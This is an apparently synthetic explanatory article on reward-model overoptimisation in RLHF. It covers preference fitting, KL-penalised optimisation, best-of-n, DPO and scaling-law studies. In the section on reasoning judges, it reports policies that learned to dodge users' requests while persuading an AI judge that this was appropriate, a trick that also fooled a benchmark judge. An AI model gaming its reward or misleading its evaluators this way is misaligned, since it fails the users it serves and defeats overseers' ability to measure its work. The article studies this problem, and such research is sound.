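# Reward-model overoptimisation, and whether alignment by preferences can be guaranteed to track human utility

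## How is a model trained on human preferences, and what could it miss?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers call the second model a reward model, or proxy reward, because its score stands in for how good an answer really is for people. Further training can keep raising the score while the answers get worse, which is called reward-model overoptimisation.

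Some tasks need no learned reward because a program can score the output, as it can for many mathematical answers and pieces of code. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that most tasks lack such a rule. Nobody has a formula for helpfulness, for example, or for a good summary. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) addressed this problem for simulated robots and Atari games by treating a person's choices as if a hidden reward function had generated them, and inferring the function from those choices. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) then applied the idea to pretrained language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

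### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe in unusual detail how they trained InstructGPT, an OpenAI model built on GPT-3. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written. The result is a policy, a model that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over answers. It is also the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, because later training starts from it and stays near it. About 40 contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

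To turn comparisons into scores, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. A person who assigns answers $x$ and $y$ the utilities $u(x)$ and $u(y)$ prefers $x$ with probability

$$P(x \succ y)=\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The number $\beta$ is the sharpness of the comparisons, or how reliably people pick the answer they value more. At $\beta=0$ they choose at random, and at very large $\beta$ they almost always pick that answer. With $\beta=5$ and a utility gap of 0.4, they pick the better answer 88% of the time.

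Fitting the reward is then ordinary maximum likelihood. Given $M$ comparisons, with winner $w_i$ and loser $l_i$ in the $i$-th, training looks for the score function under which the observed choices are most probable:

$$\hat r=\arg\max_{r}\;\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\sigma\big(r(w_i)-r(l_i)\big).$$

In practice $r$ is a language model with a final layer that outputs one number. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes the difference between two answers' scores as the log-odds that a person prefers one answer to the other.

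The formula depends only on differences in reward, so comparisons determine the reward for each prompt only up to an added constant. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this constant changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. But the fit recovers only $\beta u$, not $u$ alone, so a large gap in reward can mean either that one answer is much better or that people are very reliable at spotting a small difference.

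### Raising the reward without drifting too far

The last stage changes the policy so that its answers score well on $\hat r$, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy puts more weight on answers that the reference policy rarely gave. If the reference policy gives an answer once in a hundred tries, a new policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of $\log 100$, about 4.6 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). Behaviour can therefore change completely at a KL divergence of only a few nats.

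The penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the reference, because the reward model was trained on answers from policies close to the reference and its scores are least trustworthy elsewhere. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward is valid, and also to keep its answers varied. Ouyang and colleagues say they added it to mitigate overoptimisation.

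Instead of a penalty weight $\lambda$, one can set a KL budget $K$ and maximise reward within it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work with budgets and show that the two formulations are equivalent. Each $\lambda$ leads to a policy that spends some amount of KL, and that same policy is the best one available for that amount. (Much of the literature writes $\beta$ for the penalty weight, so a formula lifted from one paper may mean something else in another.)

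If the policy could take any shape at all, the penalised problem would have an exact solution:

$$\pi_\lambda(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(y)/\lambda\big),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes one line. Substituting $\pi_\lambda$ into the objective turns it into $\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)$, and since KL divergence is never negative, the best choice is $\pi=\pi_\lambda$. Real training only approximates this, usually with a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO.

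The solution is an exponential tilt of the reference policy, so if the reward model overrates one answer by $\delta$, the odds of that answer against any other go up by a factor of $e^{\delta/\lambda}$. When $\lambda$ is small, small errors in the reward therefore become large errors in the policy.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks why a program crashes and the model has three possible answers. Answer A offers generic advice, B finds the bug, and C confidently describes a bug that does not exist. In this invented example, their true utilities are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2, and $\beta=5$, so a perfect reward model would score them 2, 4 and 1. The fitted model scores them 2, 4 and 5, so it is right about A and B but badly wrong about C, which the reference policy produces only 1% of the time.

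| $\lambda$ | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Proxy reward | True utility | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 2.61 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 3.12 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 3.61 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 3.90 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 4.13 | 0.67 | 1.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 4.65 | 0.41 | 2.79 |
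| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 4.59 |

At first the reward model's mistake hardly matters, because C is so rare that the tilt mostly moves probability from A to B, which is what the user needs. As $\lambda$ falls further, little probability remains on A, and C's inflated score starts to move probability from B to C. The proxy reward rises the whole way down the table, but true utility peaks near $\lambda=0.7$ and then falls.

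Researchers had often observed this effect but seldom quantified it, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure it carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the example, overoptimisation begins below $\lambda=0.7$. An overoptimised policy can still be good. At $\lambda=0.5$ the policy is past its peak but still far better than the reference, though by $\lambda=0.25$ it is worse than no training at all. A developer who sees only the proxy column cannot tell these cases apart. Experiments do find such curves. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) describe true performance that can plateau or degrade beyond a certain KL budget.

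### Two ways to skip a stage

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The language model itself doesn't change, but the selection amounts to a new policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give its distribution in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If no two answers have the same proxy reward, the new policy gives answer $y$ with probability $F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$, where $F(y)$ is the chance that a single draw from the reference policy scores at most as high as $y$ and $F^-(y)$ is the chance that it scores strictly lower.

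The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling from the reference policy grows slowly, roughly as $\log n$. Beirami and colleagues prove that $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which many papers give as the exact value, is only an upper bound. If there are two equally likely answers, the policy can at most always give the better one, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is close for long answers, each of which the reference policy produces with tiny probability, as long as $n$ is not too large.

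In the three-answer example, best-of-10 reaches a true utility of 0.73 at a KL of 1.09 nats (the formula gives 1.40), which beats every row of the table. Best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter how much the reward model overrates C. But the order is still wrong, so best-of-100 picks C about 63% of the time and its true utility drops to 0.42. KL also increases very differently under the two methods in practice, so Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting any reward, while a small, well-aimed change can transform behaviour with little increase in KL.

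Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. Solving the tilt formula for the reward gives

$$\hat r(y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\lambda(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\lambda\log Z .$$

$Z$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward differences that the Bradley-Terry model uses. One can therefore put policy probabilities straight into the likelihood and train the policy on the comparisons, by maximising the sum of

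$$\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(w_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(w_i)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(l_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(l_i)}\right).$$

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as simpler and more stable to train because it needs no reinforcement learning. But DPO does not get more information out of the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues treat it as equivalent to RLHF in their idealised setting, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports overoptimisation in DPO and similar methods too.

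### What "true utility" can mean

The worked example gave each answer a true utility by assumption. In practice, someone has to specify whose utility it is, and papers use the idea in at least three ways.

The simplest reading of "human utility" is one person's utility. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model implicitly assumes this reading, because it treats all the comparisons as coming from a single hidden function and disagreement between labelers as noise. A second reading is the average utility over a population. Gölz and colleagues scale each user's utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and look for the policy with the highest mean. Using the mean is contestable. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian would still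 prefer the first.

On a third reading, human utility is what people would want if they were well informed. This is the hardest to measure and probably the closest to what most people mean by a good answer. It is also the reading that allows a comparison to be mistaken, such as when a user prefers the invented bug because it sounds more expert.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their own process was far from any of these. They say they aligned the model to the stated preferences of hired labelers, who followed instructions written by OpenAI researchers, on prompts from OpenAI customers. These groups may want different things. A customer might want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which is not necessarily what its users want.

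Experiments on overoptimisation usually avoid measuring human utility directly. Gao and colleagues treated a large fixed reward model, the "gold" reward, as the truth, used it to label the comparisons, and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. This makes true utility measurable within the experiment, but all the labels come from one judge that is correct by definition, so the experiments can show only some of what may go wrong.

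### Three gaps between the reward and the utility

A fitted reward might misrepresent true utility because it generalises from a limited set of judgements, because it combines judgements that conflict, or because the judgements themselves are biased. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, separate the first two problems and sketch the third.

**Estimation error** arises because the data are finite. In the example, if labelers compare pairs drawn from the reference policy, only about 2% of the pairs contain C. A few fluke labels, or a network that has learned from other comparisons to score confident answers highly, could produce the inflated score. More comparisons reduce this error, and unlimited data would eliminate it if two conditions hold. The comparisons must include every relevant answer, since data about A and B alone can't determine C's score. The reward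 model must also be flexible enough to represent the truth. Halpern and colleagues recount a theorem in which a linear reward, fitted to everyone's complete preferences, ranks one answer above another even though everyone prefers the second.

**Aggregation.** The reward model gives each answer a single score, even though people disagree about how good it is. Suppose three quarters of users value answer X at 0.6 and answer Y at 0.4, while the remaining quarter value X at 0 and Y at 1. Y has the higher average, 0.55 against 0.45. But with $\beta=5$, X wins 55% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward ranks X first. The minority's strong preference counts for little because a comparison records which answer won and not by how much. This happens even if nobody makes a systematic mistake, and more data would not correct it. Gölz and colleagues say that the fit constructs a "mythical" user, and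 they measure the resulting loss of average utility, called distortion, in the limit of infinitely many comparisons.

It is hard to tell from the labels how much disagreement reflects different tastes and how much reflects inconsistent choices. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If all pairs were equally difficult, that figure would fit labelers with identical tastes who each picked the better answer 84% of the time, but it would also fit perfectly consistent labelers who split 84 to 16 on every pair. Most of InstructGPT's training comparisons were labeled by only one contractor, so the dataset could do little to distinguish these explanations.

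**Feedback** may not reflect what is good for the person who gives it, or for the person it is meant to serve. In an early example, Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarisation models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and that labelers preferred the results even to human-written summaries. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. Dai and Fleisig model the general problem by treating a person's true utility as a weighted sum of an answer's features, while the person's labels follow a sum with different weights, which might overvalue length or flattery.

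The feedback gap would also remain with unlimited data. If labelers consistently judged answer C as though its utility were 1.0, a perfect fit to their choices would give exactly the rewards 2, 4 and 5, and every number in the table above would stay the same. Better labeling can help, however. Stiennon and colleagues trained and monitored their labelers closely, and the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. That brings the labels closer to the researchers' idea of a good summary, which may differ from the reader's.

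## How much does true quality gain as optimisation and preference data grow?

Plotting true quality against KL divergence takes many judgements, because someone has to compare answers from many policies that often differ only slightly. Gao and colleagues thought this too expensive to do with people, so they used a gold reward model instead. Several later studies use the same design. A 2026 theorem sets an upper bound on how much quality can be gained from a given number of comparisons.

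### The fitted curves

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. The proxies were smaller models of the same GPT-3 family, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. For each pair of sampled answers, Gao and colleagues labelled the one with the higher gold score as the winner, so their 100,000 comparisons contained no noise. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-$n$ or PPO, and measured the gold reward relative to the reference policy's average.

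KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so they worked with its square root, $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Two simple formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The values of $a$ and $b$ differ by method and proxy. The coefficient $a$ sets how steeply the gold reward rises, and $b$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. Setting each curve's derivative to zero gives its peak.

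| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $a/(2b)$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Gain at the peak | $a^2/(4b)$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

Best-of-$n$ loses its whole gain in true quality at four times the KL of the peak, and reinforcement learning loses its gain at about 7.4 times. If quality under best-of-$n$ peaked at $n=100$, it would not fall back to the reference policy's level until $n$ reached about 5 million.

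Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted and extrapolated best, not by deriving them from a theory. They warn that the RL formula is probably wrong near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite. The best evidence is for the best-of-$n$ formula, which they chose using data up to $n=1{,}000$ (a KL of about 6 nats). It then accurately predicted the results of a later experiment that went up to $n=60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

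The curves are also averages over many prompts, and the curve for a single prompt can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a small proxy of 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked an answer about a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 then picked an answer about potholes, with a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

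At the same KL, reinforcement learning gained less than best-of-$n$ and overoptimised less. The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak.

Surprisingly, the KL penalty did not change the gold reward at any given KL. A larger penalty made training settle at a smaller KL, so it worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues had some evidence that this result depends on the training settings, and they ran their other RL experiments without a penalty.

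### Larger models and more comparisons

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. With the policy and the data held fixed, both best-of-$n$ coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of $a$ fitted every proxy and only $b$ shrank with size. Larger proxies therefore produced the same initial climb but a later peak. The shift can be large, since raising $a/b$ by 1 multiplies the distance at the peak by $e$.

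More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Collecting new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.693 on held-out comparisons. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and four passes over the same 2,000 lowered it only to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Above the threshold, the gold reward rose steadily with data, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how $a$ and $b$ depend on the amount of data.

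Policy size mattered less than one might expect. When policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters were optimised against the same proxy, the larger one started from better answers and so gained less. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards.

Gao and colleagues also used the RL formula to estimate what happens if developers collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model during training. Suppose they do this $k$ times at equal intervals, that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in each round, and that the distances add up. The gold reward is then

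$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k),$$

which moves the peak $k$ times further out and makes it $k$ times higher. That can't continue indefinitely, and they expect the formula to fail once the rounds become very short. It does suggest why fresh data collected along the way may be worth more than one large batch at the start.

### Direct methods and human judges

True quality also rises and then falls as optimisation increases under DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use the same policy probabilities but different loss functions. It trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven penalty weights. GPT-4's comparisons of each model's summaries with those in the dataset served as the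 gold reward.

For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. With larger budgets, the models often peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of their best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about as well as the RL formula, so the data are stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for any particular equation describing it.

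An example in the same paper shows how DPO can go wrong without a reward model. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons between the first and second, with each winning once. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of these two answers, so any policy that gives them equal probability is optimal. One such policy splits its probability evenly between them, but another puts almost all of it on the third answer, which does not appear in the data.

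Gold reward doesn't fall in every experiment. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports no fall for best-of-$n$ up to $n=256$ (a KL of about 4.5 nats), and no clear fall in a pilot run of reinforcement learning.

All of these curves depend on a model as judge, but Stiennon and colleagues had tested overoptimisation with human judges two years before Gao and colleagues published. They optimised summarisation policies to different degrees against an early version of their reward model, one of them as far as a KL of 250, and asked their labelers to compare the results with reference summaries. As optimisation went on, the labelers' preferences fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two were negatively correlated. So the hump isn't an artefact of using a model as judge, although this was one task and one reward model, and nobody fitted a formula to the results.

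### A ceiling set by the data

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but could not say how the achievable gain depends on it. Aouad and colleagues ask how much any training method could gain from $M$ comparisons within a KL budget $K$.

They work with a very simple model. There is a large stock of possible answers, and each has a true quality drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. Someone picks $M$ pairs of answers to compare without knowing their quality or which prompt will come up. The reference policy knows nothing about quality, so its answers are worth $\mu$ on average. The trained policy sees the results of all the comparisons and then picks an answer relevant to the prompt. Its expected gain $\Delta$ over the reference policy satisfies

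$$\Delta\;\le\; s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $s$ measures how much the quality of answers varies, so the bound is in units of $s$. The table gives the bound for $p=0.01$ and a KL budget large enough not to affect it.

| Comparisons $M$ | Expected number of relevant answers in the data (at most) | Largest possible gain | KL beyond which a larger budget cannot raise the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
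| 1,000 | 20 | $2.47s$ | 3.0 nats |
| 10,000 | 200 | $3.26s$ | 5.3 nats |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | $3.90s$ | 7.6 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | $4.45s$ | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000,000 | 2,000,000 | $5.39s$ | 14.5 nats |

These are large gains. An answer $3.26s$ above the mean is better than all but about one in 1,800. But the ceiling rises very slowly as comparisons are added. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million adds $1.19s$, and the next hundredfold increase adds only $0.94s$. Doubling the ceiling for 10,000 comparisons would take about 82 billion comparisons.

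In this model, extra data doesn't help when the KL budget is tight. With $K=5$, the gain can't exceed $3.16s$ however many comparisons there are. Each tenfold increase in data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of KL, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the budget grow like $\log(pM)$. This advice is hard to apply directly because nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset.

### Where the two limits come from

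The limit from $K$ uses a standard inequality of information theory. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and any function $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\log\mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{f}\big].$$

Let $P$ describe the trained policy's answers and $Q$ the reference policy's, and take $f=t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the quality of the chosen answer and $t$ is any positive number. Under the reference policy $R$ is Gaussian, so the last term equals $t^2s^2/2$. The KL term is at most $K$. Dividing by $t$ leaves

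$$\Delta\;\le\;\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t s^2}{2},$$

and the best choice, $t=\sqrt{2K}/s$, gives $\Delta\le s\sqrt{2K}$.

Best-of-$n$ comes close to this limit when the proxy is perfect. The best of 200 Gaussian draws is on average $2.75s$ above the mean. By the usual formula, best-of-200 has a KL of 4.3 nats, and the limit at that KL is $2.93s$. Getting a slightly better answer from the tail of a Gaussian requires searching many more candidates, and KL grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

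This half of the argument holds whenever the tails of the quality distribution are at least as thin as a Gaussian's. Utilities between 0 and 1 always meet this condition with $s=1/2$, so no policy within $K$ nats can raise average utility on that scale by more than $\sqrt{K/2}$.

The limit from $M$ is a counting argument. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and on average at most $2pM$ of these are relevant to the prompt. The data reveal nothing about any other answer, so choosing one is worth $\mu$ on average. The trained policy therefore can't do better than to pick the best relevant answer in the data. Let $Z$ be the amount by which that answer exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none does. Since $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over those answers,

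$$t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]\;\le\;\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big]\;\le\;\log(1+2pM)+\frac{t^2s^2}{2}.$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality. What remains is the same minimisation as before, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$.

The counting argument is generous, because it treats the quality of every answer in the data as known exactly. A comparison only shows which of two answers is better. To find out what comparisons can really achieve, Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset that compares every pair within a fixed set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which reveals their complete ranking. As the KL budget and the number of relevant ranked answers grow, the gain approaches

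$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}.$$

They describe the two bounds as within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of each other. That is right for enormous datasets, but the gap can be wider at realistic sizes. With $p=0.01$, their guarantee does not apply until there are 80,000 comparisons. With a million, only about 14 of the ranked answers are relevant to a typical prompt, and the best of 14 draws is on average $1.7s$ above the mean, compared with a ceiling of $4.45s$. Choosing the pairs more cleverly might close some of this gap.

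The same ceiling holds for noisy comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The construction still works if one ranks answers by the share of their comparisons they win, because the errors average out as the set grows. But the constant in the guarantee then depends on how noisy the comparisons are.

### A plateau rather than a fall

The theorem's upper bound on the gain in true quality, as a function of $d$, rises in a straight line of slope $\sqrt2\,s$ until the data run out, then stays flat. The linear term in Gao and colleagues' formulas has the same shape as the rising part. Their term with $b$, which pulls the curve down, has no counterpart in the theorem, so the theorem does not imply that quality declines.

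The proxy in the construction gives each answer its expected quality given the data, so an answer that appears in no comparison gets exactly the average, $\mu$. A policy that maximises this proxy does not favour an unfamiliar answer over one known to be good. A neural network instead extrapolates, and may give an unfamiliar answer a very high score. The fall in true quality comes from such errors, which the theorem leaves out. Raising $K$ above about $\log(pM)$ therefore brings no gain in the model, and whether it does harm depends on the proxy.

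### Testing the predicted growth

Aouad and colleagues then checked whether gains grow like $\sqrt{\log M}$. Their gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from the Arena chatbot-comparison website, sampled 600 answers to each, and paired the answers to get 300,000 comparisons. Smaller datasets contained fewer prompts, down to 600 comparisons on two prompts. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached at any $n$.

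The gains grew very slowly. For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form $c_0+c_1\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance, while a curve linear in $\sqrt M$ explained 80.3% and one linear in $M$ only 57.1%. The results were similar for the larger proxies, and when exponential tilting replaced best-of-$n$. With Bradley-Terry noise, which reversed about a third of the labels, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve explained slightly less of the variance, between 95% and 96%.

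That rules out growth anywhere near proportional to the data. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over plain $\log M$ is much weaker. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variance on noiseless labels and did marginally better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ on noisy ones, and no statistical test separated the two. The tests do favour $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies on noiseless labels. The experiment could hardly have distinguished the two curves decisively, because they have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When matched at both ends, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise.

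It is also unclear how far the experiment tests the theorem's explanation. In the theorem, data help only if the same answers that people compared are available for the new prompt. The experiment's test prompts and answers were all new, so read literally $p$ was zero and the proxies should not have gained at all. They gained because neural networks generalise from one prompt to another. Aouad and colleagues reasonably call $p$ a stylised measure of such generalisation, but then the theorem suggests the shape of the curve without quite explaining it. The gold scores were not Gaussian either, and on four prompts that they examined, the distributions were all skewed towards low scores.

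The reported gains are peaks, and finding them required the gold reward, which a developer doesn't have. The experiment also reweighted or selected answers from the reference policy rather than training a new one. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

### Reward models that write a verdict

Generative reward models, a newer kind, are language models that read the answers and write a verdict, sometimes after reasoning about them. They often do well on fixed test sets of comparisons. Two studies from 2026 tested whether they are also better to train against.

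Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied creative writing. Their gold model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes and was right on 79% of new pairs. They trained smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce the gold model's verdicts, some answering immediately and others reasoning first. Each judge then supervised a policy through online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new pairs of stories and the judge picks the winners.

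At every size, the judges that reasoned agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately produced the better policy, as measured by the gold model's Elo ratings (a score computed from wins and losses, as in chess). For example, with the 4-billion-parameter judges, the policy trained under the judge that answered immediately peaked at 961, while the policy trained under the judge that reasoned peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. An untrained version of the reasoning judge agreed with the gold model only 60% of the time, compared with 83% after training, yet its policy ended higher, at 542.

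Making the judge larger generally helped, even when it was already larger than the policy, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for ordinary reward models. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set did not reliably predict the quality of the resulting policy, and partly trained judges sometimes gave better policies than the same judges did once further training had made them more accurate. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation. These results cast doubt on this, at least for judges of different kinds.

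Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about reasoning. They trained Qwen3 judges of up to 14 billion parameters to imitate the scores of a gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. When policies were trained against judges that scored answers immediately, their gold scores showed the familiar rise and fall. Policies trained against judges that reasoned first received very high gold scores on both training and new prompts.

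A difference in training may explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues trained their judges to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning and found this essential, as judges that learned to reason by trial and error alone did worse. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by trial and error, and their gold model wrote no reasoning to copy. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to copy the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, the model they had built the gold model from, but it agreed with the gold model only 65% of the time, compared with 83% for trial and error. They caution that their reasoning and non-reasoning judges also differed in training method.

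The high scores in the second study were partly spurious. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the policies had learned to avoid doing what the user asked while persuading the gold judge that this was appropriate. Measured by gold reward alone, the training had succeeded without overoptimisation. The same trick worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular benchmark, where an 8-billion-parameter model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

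### What a synthetic gold reward cannot show

The gold reward is itself a learned model and can fail in the same way as the proxy. InstructGPT's reward model learned from human comparisons of fairly ordinary answers, so its scores are also extrapolations when the policy moves far from the reference. A fall in gold reward may therefore exaggerate or understate the real loss of quality, and a continued rise may not reflect a real gain, as was partly the case for Liu and colleagues. Raychev and colleagues say explicitly that their gold model's agreement with Reddit votes on human-written stories does not show that it judges optimised stories well.

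A second gold model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, two gold models have a correlation of 0.925 on reference outputs, but optimisation moves a policy away from such outputs. Gao and colleagues also worry that if reward models tend to resemble each other, a proxy may track a gold model better than it would track people, which would make overoptimisation look milder in experiments than it is. Experimenters usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates how human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, but nobody knows what ratio of sizes would imitate it correctly.

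Even a perfect gold model would show only estimation error, because a single judge that is right by definition rules out disagreement and mistaken labels. Gao and colleagues name the absence of mistaken labels as the main limitation of their study. A labeler can make such a mistake simply by choosing an answer that only appears to do what was asked.

Real human data remove some of these problems. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an experiment that splits a preference dataset in half, trains a reward model on each half, and optimises against the first while tracking the second's score. This detects a policy that exploits quirks of one half of the data, but not a bias that labelers brought to both halves, because both reward models will have learned it. Stiennon and colleagues had people judge the optimised answers directly. This avoids the need for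 a second reward model, but labelers who reward a confident tone when they produce the training data will probably reward it again when they judge the answers.

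## Why does true quality fall when an imperfect reward is pushed further?

A reward model scores every answer with some error. A policy that searches for the highest score finds both good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. The share of a high score that comes from error depends on how common very large errors are, and on whether they are more common among bad answers.

Suppose the proxy reward is $\hat r=V+X$, where $V$ is an answer's true utility and $X$ is the reward model's error, and that over the reference policy's answers $V$ and $X$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. An answer with a proxy reward of $t$ then has an expected utility of $t/2$, because $V$ and $X$ have the same distribution and each contributes half the score on average. Best-of-100 sampling picks an answer with an average proxy reward of 3.55 and an average utility of 1.77. Choosing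 among the same 100 answers by true utility would give an average utility of 2.51.

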